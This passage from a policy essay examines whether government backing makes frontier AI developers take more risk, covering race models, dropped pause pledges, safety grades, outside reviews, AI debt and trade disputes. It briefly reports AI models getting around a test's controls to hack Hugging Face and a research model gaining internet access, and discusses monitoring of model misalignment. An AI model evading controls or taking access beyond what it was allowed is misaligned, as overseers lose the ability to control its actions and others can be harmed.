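*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Some models responded to private risk much more strongly than people had. The table gives the share of choices that were unsafe at each maximum risk, both for the models and for the people in the July experiment. The last column gives the change in that share, in percentage points, from the lowest risk to the highest.

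| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, working unsafely in almost every round at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Protection against loss would matter a great deal for a player like that, but hardly at all for GPT-5 nano, which mostly worked safely at every level.

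Each figure for a model comes from only ten races, and a model may not have understood the game it was playing. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Unsafe work rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when a sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. Among human players, measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played.

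Together, the two experiments suggest that people don't all respond to protection in the same way, though neither is good evidence of what the head of a frontier developer would do with billions of dollars at stake. The July results also suggest that removing protection from one developer may not slow it much if its competitors are still racing.

### Rival patrons

A race between developers becomes harder to stop when different governments back them. Suppose two states each have a developer like the one in the earlier example, and working fast raises a developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points and lowers its rival's by the same amount. Both start with a prize of 100 and work carefully, and each has a 40% chance of winning. If one government raises its developer's prize to 150, that developer works fast, so its chance rises to 50% and its rival's falls to 30%.

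The rival still has no reason to work fast for a prize of 100, but its government can also raise the prize to 150. Both developers then work fast and each again has a 40% chance of winning, so neither government gains an advantage by promising more. The probability of at least one accident rises from about 2% to about 12%. In practice, a developer without state backing might also work faster, much as competitors of protected banks took more risk.

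Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states need not end up in this position. They consider a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost all mental tasks. Supporters of such a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that it makes racing more dangerous, because a system able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it.

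They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it can expect 10*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint is better if *q* is more than 1/9, so with these payoffs a state needs very little trust in its rival to choose restraint.

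The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 8 instead of 2, *q* would have to be more than 1/3. If it were more than 10, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Katzke and Futerman reject. Officials who have invested heavily in a national champion, or who doubt that superintelligence is hard to control, may put the value closer to 10 than to 2.

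Distrust alone can start a race, even if officials take the danger seriously. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers equally disastrous. A government concerned above all with its own survival would build it.

### Whether backing can slow a race

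A government can reduce competitive pressure by putting one developer so far ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because competitors can no longer keep up and the developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result requires the developer to bear some of the losses from a disaster, so a government that also promised to cover all such losses could not rely on it.

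A moderate subsidy can have the opposite effect, since it intensifies competition without ending it. In many versions of the model, helping the developer that fears a disaster less makes everyone safer, so it is not always best to help the most cautious one. With a lead, the less cautious developer has less reason to cut corners, while the cautious developer does not sacrifice as much safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not prove them in general, so the patterns are warnings against simple rules for choosing which developer to back.

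Their case for a very large subsidy also assumes that the reward for winning is fixed. They acknowledge that the argument would not strictly hold if, even without competition, developers valued more capable AI for its own sake or wanted it sooner. Developers do earn more from better models, so a leader with no serious rival might keep hurrying.

A developer that leads its domestic competitors still faces foreign ones, and a lead over a foreign state could provoke that state. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear power about to fall permanently behind might attack the leader's data centres or try to steal its models. That power would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

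A government can also slow all its developers at once. If only one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all of them, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on such research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. Even a common rule that delayed the most advanced models by no more than a year would lower the probability to 47%.

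Safety requirements reduce the risk of catastrophe less if they don't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety rises from 5% to 25%, the developers respond by racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the voluntary safety accord developers signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race.

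In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a government may be able to help more cheaply when the danger is moderate. Racing and restraint are then both stable, so good reason to believe that competitors are holding back may be enough to make a developer hold back too. Outside inspectors could provide that reason by reporting on unreleased models, which would shorten the time in which a developer can cheat undetected. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but each government would have to let the other learn what its best developers had built.

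## Emboldenment: whether backed AI developers have taken more risk

A developer is emboldened if government backing leads it to take a risk that it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a developer would test a new model for six weeks without backing, but tests for only four because it has backing. The two missing weeks are the effect of emboldenment, even if every competitor tests for only three. A developer that would have tested for three weeks with or without backing is careless but not emboldened. This definition covers both moral hazard and the extra hurry that a larger reward creates.

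Nobody can observe the same developer with and without state backing at the same time, so the evidence has to be indirect. If backing emboldens developers, they should take more risk after receiving it than before, and those with more backing should take more risk than those with less. People inside the companies might also cite government support as a reason for a risky decision.

All of these signs can mislead. The Pentagon made its awards in the summer of 2025, when models were also improving quickly, so a later rise in risk-taking could have another cause. Governments may also have picked companies that were already unusually careful or reckless. An executive who took a risk in the hope of a rescue would have good reason to give some other explanation.

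### The end of unilateral pause pledges

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

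Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals, and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models. Sabina Nong, who studies developers' safety practices, told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider such a pause only if its competitors did the same (*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026).

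Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its danger thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Second, politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety, so the government action Anthropic had hoped for did not happen. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

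Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic changed its policy in the same month that it broke with the Pentagon, which makes emboldenment an unlikely explanation but does not rule it out. Anthropic had held its Pentagon award since the previous summer and may have drafted the new policy while it still expected to keep the work. But if the award had caused the change, we would expect Anthropic to have restored the pledge after losing the award, and in July outside reviewers were still urging it to do so. The change also does not look like a concession to the Pentagon, because that February Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic did not mention the dispute in its published explanation.

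Other developers weakened their pledges too. OpenAI attached similar conditions about competitors, while Google DeepMind and Meta abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally. Google and OpenAI had Pentagon awards, Anthropic lost one, and Meta was not among the four companies that received them in 2025. Since these companies had such different relations to the government but all weakened their pledges, the cause is more likely to be something they share.

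Dropping a pledge is also different from taking a risk. A promise to stop at a certain threshold has no effect until a model reaches it. A weaker pledge makes it easier for the developer to continue past that point without the safeguards it once thought necessary, but the risk comes from actually doing so.

Between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies also dropped their bans on military uses of their models. Governments clearly influenced this decision, since the companies could not supply militaries that did not want to buy. The risks are serious. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) refers to a reported link between Anthropic's technology and an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. Military work counts as emboldenment only in a trivial sense, because the risk is part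 of the service the government is buying. Better evidence would be a developer that took extra risks with its other models because it felt protected.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI was on much better terms with the government than Anthropic was. In August 2026, a month after news that it had offered a 5% stake, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its own research.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for pausing and restricting some of its model development: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research runs where they could execute code or use tools with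 access to the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

OpenAI reported that these measures came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under the new rules, staff who receive an alert must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

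OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. During the second pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

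The pauses show that a favoured developer can still put safety ahead of speed. They are weaker evidence against a milder form of emboldenment, because each followed an incident. A developer that felt protected might have left gaps in its safeguards in the spring and closed them only after something went wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. It says it had concentrated on the runs it thought most dangerous, which would explain the gap even if OpenAI had no hope of government protection.

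In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) noted. OpenAI was in favour with the government and Anthropic had quarrelled with it, but they ended up responding to dangerous incidents in much the same way.

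### Safety grades and state backing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes safety grades for leading developers twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. A score of 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Developer | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer score | Examples of backing |
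|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Pentagon award, lost in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Pentagon award |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Pentagon award |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Defence partnerships |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | State-backed investors |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | China's general support for AI |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Pentagon award |
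| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | China's general support for AI |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | State investor and military agreement |

The four companies that received Pentagon awards in 2025 have an average score of 1.90, compared with 0.77 for the other five. Emboldenment predicts the opposite. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, because only four of the 126 ways to pick four companies out of the nine give an average that high.

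But the Pentagon chose leading American developers, most of which had more money and longer experience than the others. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that he would not speculate on whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been working on AI the longest.

The result reverses if backing is measured by state investment. Z.ai and Mistral, the two companies in the table with state investors, average about 0.6, while the other seven average 1.47. Of the 36 possible pairs of companies, five have an average at least as low as that of Z.ai and Mistral, so a gap of this size could easily be a coincidence. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of backing from the effects of nationality, wealth and age. The grades of the four Pentagon suppliers also range from C+ to F, so something other than the award must explain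 most of the difference between them.

Changes over time fit the theory slightly better. Anthropic kept its C+ over the period when it lost its Pentagon work, while the grades of OpenAI and xAI, which kept theirs, both fell. But Google DeepMind's grade did not change, and DeepSeek's fell as far as xAI's without any Pentagon award. The summer edition also added an indicator for military use of AI, so a developer could lose marks for defence work itself. That would make backed companies look less safe even if they had not changed how they tested or released their models.

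### What outside reviewers can verify

The institute's experts relied on public documents and developers' survey answers, but METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, has seen internal material. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

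Jurkovic and colleagues thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

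If the risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, it can rise as models improve, even when the developer is just as careful as before. Suppose a developer's safeguards fail to stop 5% of a model's attempts at serious harm. If last year's model would succeed in 1% of the attempts that got through and this year's would succeed in 10%, the risk from each attempt has risen tenfold with the same safeguards. A rise in risk after a government award is therefore poor evidence of emboldenment unless the developer's precautions also became weaker.

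METR had much more access for two assessments published on 5 November 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with private data, the reviewers could not be certain whether the models had crossed it, which supports Anthropic's complaint that such thresholds are hard to apply.

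Much of that data remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, so competition also limits what the public can learn about a developer's safety.

These reviews measure how dangerous the models are, but a test of emboldenment has to establish why the developer accepted the danger. The most useful evidence would be internal records from before and after a government award that show how long tests lasted, which safeguards managers rejected and what reasons they gave at the time.

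### Debt and the hope of a rescue

Financial risk is easier to see. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest cloud data centres, would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year. This was more than twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with investment-grade credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

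The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer, so officials have more reason to fear that failure.

Spending on this scale is a large financial risk, but it is emboldenment only if companies or their lenders were less cautious because they hoped for a rescue. The timing offers little evidence that they were. The White House refused a backstop in November 2025, which should have slowed the boom if hope of a rescue had been driving it, but the hyperscalers' bond sales more than doubled the next year.

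Lenders may not have believed the refusal, or rising demand for AI may have mattered more to them. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon also earn large profits and can borrow without a government's help, so their bond sales are weak evidence of how lenders treat a developer that loses money, such as OpenAI.

Bond prices would be better evidence than the amount borrowed. In the earlier example, a lender who saw a 10% chance of default and a 50% chance of a rescue asked for $103.16 back on a $100 loan. If an official refusal convinced the lender that the chance of a rescue was only 10%, it would ask for $105.93. If the interest rate on a developer's debt jumped by nearly three percentage points within days of the refusal, that would suggest lenders had been expecting the government to step in. Economists would also need to check that rates had not jumped as much for equally risky borrowers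 outside AI.

Credit ratings could also reveal an expectation of government help, as Fitch's opinions on outside support did for banks. If an agency rated an AI developer more highly for that reason, the developer could probably borrow more cheaply.

The Bank of England's totals cannot show whether state backing has had an effect, because investors might buy the same bonds purely for the borrowers' expected profits. Leicht gives no price data either. Even if there is an effect, it might be hard to detect, as it was when Germany's savings banks lost their guarantee.

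The best evidence of financial emboldenment is therefore OpenAI's request for loan guarantees and Friar's remark. These show that the company wanted public support for its borrowing, but not that it borrowed more because it expected that support.

Large financial commitments could affect safety if a developer rushed out models to pay its bills. OpenAI's August pause delayed its largest training run despite the company's commitments, which suggests that this pressure has limits.

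### Competition, investors, belief and weak regulation

Competition explains more of this record than backing does. It accounts for weakened pledges at companies with and without Pentagon awards, and Anthropic's executive gave it as a reason. It also explains why Anthropic did not slow down after losing the Pentagon's favour. In November 2026 the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls for restraint, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Even Tegmark, a harsh critic of the developers, told Krishan that people who work for them feel "trapped in this race". Participants in the experimental race responded more to an opponent's last move than to their own risk of a setback.

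Backing can make competition fiercer by increasing the reward for winning, so the two explanations overlap. But the Pentagon awards were tiny compared with OpenAI's losses and probably did little to intensify competition. The prospect of much larger contracts or favourable laws might have mattered more, although Anthropic did not mention such a motive when explaining its new policy, nor did OpenAI when explaining the August pause.

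Investor pressure fits the evidence less well. It should affect companies that depend on outside money more than those that can pay for AI from other profits. Yet Google DeepMind and Meta, which can draw on advertising profits, dropped their pause pledges entirely, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept conditional versions. Investors may still have influenced how fast all four released products.

Developers could also take risks without government backing because they believe in the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all signed a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, and all continued to build it. An executive who thinks a less careful rival would otherwise build it first has a reason to continue. This motive is hard to test because leaders throughout the industry seem to share it. It also does not explain why developers made firm pledges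 and later weakened them, unless their expectations about rivals had changed.

Weak regulation and state backing overlap as explanations, because a government that blocks safety laws for the benefit of developers is giving them a form of backing. Anthropic listed the "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for revising its policy, the closest its explanation comes to blaming the government. But it was complaining that officials had not imposed similar duties on everyone, which is a different motive from feeling safe because it expected their protection.

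Regulation has also become stricter in some places. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, even though several had weakened their promises to pause. Laws that require a developer to describe its precautions can improve disclosure without making the developer stop when those precautions fail.

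### Whether closeness to government makes developers more careful

Governments have also slowed the release of dangerous models. The Commerce Department's export controls of June 2026 forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's abilities, and OpenAI did not release the model to the public until 9 July.

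A developer that works closely with officials may take more care because officials can warn it about threats that only intelligence agencies know of and can test a model before criminals get hold of it. The developer also has future government business to lose. This franchise value might help explain why OpenAI announced an expensive pause instead of hiding its problems.

The federal government has become more interested in these dangers. In October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which first met the same month. At that meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also ordered work on a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

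However, the restrictions of June and July are weak evidence that friendship with the government leads to restrictions on developers. Officials restricted both Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon, and OpenAI, which was in favour. The government's legal power over American companies explains both cases, and it would have that power even if it gave developers no support. Closeness can also reduce caution. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, which would have required Anthropic to give up limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A developer more anxious to please the government might have agreed.

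Government checks before release also come too late for some accidents. The model that gained internet access in September was still a research model, so a state backer could have prevented that incident only by checking how OpenAI trained its models.

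## Entrapment: states drawn into developers' disputes

A developer that expects its government to protect it may defy a foreign regulator it would otherwise obey, and this may draw the government into a trade war. This is entrapment if the trade war serves only the developer's interest. But governments often defend companies for their own reasons, so a government that takes a company's side is not necessarily entrapped.

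### Entanglement and entrapment

The political scientist Tongfi Kim distinguished entanglement from entrapment in *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (2011). An alliance entangles a state when it compels the state to help an ally in a costly venture that brings the state no profit. Entrapment is the narrower case in which the ally caused the trouble with a risky or aggressive policy that the alliance agreement did not cover. Knowingly honouring an expensive promise therefore counts only as entanglement.

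Suppose a government would lose 10 in a trade war over a company's fine, and the result would be worth 6 to the country. If the government deserted the company, it would lose 5 in credibility. It loses a net 4 by fighting and 5 by staying out, so it fights and is entangled. It is also entrapped if the company broke a rule that it would have obeyed without the government's support. If the result were worth 12 to the country, the government would gain by fighting even if it had promised the company nothing.

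Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948 and found only five in which an alliance appeared to have drawn the United States in. These were the Vietnam War, two crises over Taiwan, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these cases, the United States had other important motives, limited its help or was held back by its allies. Beckley also found seven cases in which the United States broke a promise or restrained an ally from attacking others. Beckley mostly blames American overreach on leaders who define the national interest too broadly, which the political scientist Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment".

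Jennifer Lind's objection that Beckley's definition excludes most cases matters even more for companies. If anything officials call a national interest counts as the state's own motive, no company can entrap a government. A fairer test is whether the government would have acted without the developer, and whether the developer was bolder because it expected support.

In theory, a government should find a company easier to refuse than an ally. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) reports Kim's view that entrapment is usually a small problem for stronger states, because they can prevent it and can refuse to go along. A developer also has no treaty to appeal to. But unlike a foreign government, it can legally fund election campaigns in its home country. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that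 supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. A developer with enough influence could change what officials believe is in the national interest.

### How a developer's quarrel reaches its government

In the simplest case, a developer that is fined or banned abroad can ask its own government to retaliate with tariffs. A developer that accuses a foreign competitor of copying its model may have little hope of winning in the courts of the competitor's country, so it has a reason to ask its government for sanctions instead. A company with a data centre overseas can hire guards, but it would need a government to defend the site against missiles.

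A government that invests public money in a developer shares the developer's losses. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, and a government fund that owned 5% of its shares would bear $75 million of that. The sum is small for a government, but officials could describe the fine as a foreign raid on the public's savings.

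A foreign government may also blame a developer's home state for harm that the developer causes. Hansen (2026) recounts in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the controls on a test and hacked Hugging Face. If they had hacked a hospital abroad, that country's government might have demanded an explanation from the US government as well as from OpenAI. Closer government supervision of developers makes such demands more likely. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an executive order of June 2026 requires American companies to give the government access to their newest models before release. Officials who had inspected a model would find it harder to deny responsibility for its behaviour.

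### European and British rules for American companies

The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts the business practices of the largest online platforms and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Five of the seven companies it covers are American. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026) calls the law discriminatory. The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. The European Commission says its technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies" (quoted in TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*).

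In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act. That August the United States and the EU promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but they evidently disagreed about which barriers were unjustified. In December the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a separate law on online content. Days later Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, complained that the trade agreement had promised American companies fair treatment, according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). On 16 December Greer's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies.

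A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the EU's content rules, and two others led campaign groups founded in Britain. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms censor American opinions. President Macron called the bans intimidation.

The dispute grew on 23 July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million. Feng's *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (2026) explains that the Commission found Google had favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results and stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. Greer replied that the EU's fines on Google alone now exceeded 2% of the EU's budget. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports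 that Trump, who said the EU had given no explanation, announced the next day that the United States would investigate the EU's trade practices. The investigation would use Section 301 of a 1974 trade law, which lets the government retaliate against foreign practices that burden American commerce.

The American government would probably have fought over these rules even if no AI developer had been involved. Google and X belong to groups that develop frontier models, but the fines concerned search, an app store and a social network. The United States opened a Section 301 investigation of France's digital services tax in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. It also has trade to protect. Broadbent and colleagues put its 2022 surplus with the EU in digitally deliverable services at $104 billion.

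Trump's government has political motives too. When it opened a similar investigation of Brazil in July 2025, it cited attacks on American social media companies, but also ethanol, deforestation and electronic payments (USTR, 2025). Days earlier, Trump had threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff and complained about the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. In such cases the state is pursuing its own aims rather than being entrapped, because the technology companies' grievances are one of several arguments for a policy the president already wanted.

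There is some evidence that American companies expected support from their government. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta would work with Trump to resist governments that were going after American companies. That July Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers safety, copyright and transparency. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. If hope of American protection had generally made developers defiant, more of them would probably have refused.

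Google's case is also poor evidence of boldness, because the Commission opened its investigation in March 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Google could not have adopted those practices in the hope that Trump would defend them with tariffs. It may have resisted changing them for longer because it expected help, but nothing in the public record shows this.

A British dispute involved a frontier model directly. On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor, and Sarah Rogers, an American State Department official, warned that Washington might respond if Britain banned X. Within days X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Musk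 gave way on the main complaint even though the American government was unusually sympathetic to him, so it did not have to decide whether to carry out its threat.

American pressure on Britain over other digital rules had begun earlier. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over issues including food standards and Britain's 2% tax on the revenues of search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. The British government says the tax makes these companies pay for the value they get from British users, while American officials say it singles out American companies. Food standards have nothing to do with AI developers, which again suggests that the American government was bargaining for itself.

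The dispute most resembles entrapment in the harm it could do to other American industries. Washington called the Google fine a source of "massive uncertainty" for American exporters, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). If the trade deal collapsed, American farmers and manufacturers could lose sales because of a quarrel over search results. So far the government has acted more cautiously than it has threatened to. It proposed a 15% tariff on European goods in November 2026, but USTR (2026) based the finding behind that proposal on excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital rules.

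### Chinese laboratories and copied models

American developers have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The technique is common and often legitimate. Companies use it, for example, to make smaller versions of their own models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China.

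The American government made a similar accusation on 8 September 2026. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process), "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies added that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of this data. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and slightly alter their models' answers to users suspected of copying.

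China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones that have trained on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence. The agencies did list the models that each company had allegedly copied, but readers cannot check the list without the developers' records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that even if every item is correct, the disclosures do not measure how much copying has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

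The US government had its own reasons to act. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before any of these complaints, and Fried describes its concern about access to models as an extension of the same policy. In June 2026 it also cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models over Anthropic's objections, which indicates that it was protecting its own interests.

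The US government has also ignored developers' advice on China. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips there, and Dario Amodei publicly attacked the decision the following month. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reviewed the government's response to distillation in mid-October. By then the government had offered warnings and technical advice but had not put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. A month later Hansen was still urging Congress to pass a bill against model theft. This resembles Beckley's finding that the United States usually limits what it does for its allies.

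The developers may have influenced the timing. They hold the account records that reveal copying, so officials probably depended on them for some of the evidence, although intelligence agencies have their own sources. A developer that exaggerated the threat could in principle draw the government into a larger confrontation than the facts justified. That would be a form of entrapment, but no public evidence so far shows that this happened.

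The developers also risked little by complaining, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China and had few sales there to lose. Anthropic repeated its accusations in October 2026, long after its break with the Pentagon, when it had less reason than most developers to count on the government's goodwill. Its response then was mainly technical. Zhou reports that it restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

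China is a better candidate for entrapment in this dispute than the United States. Its developers allegedly broke American companies' terms of use, and its government then threatened to retaliate on their behalf. State-backed investors also own part of Z.ai (Zhipu), one of the six companies. But the companies had a commercial motive to copy whether or not Beijing protected them, because copying saves time and money. Beijing also wants a strong AI industry and has opposed American technology restrictions for years, so it would probably have defended the companies for its own reasons.

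### Data centres in the Gulf

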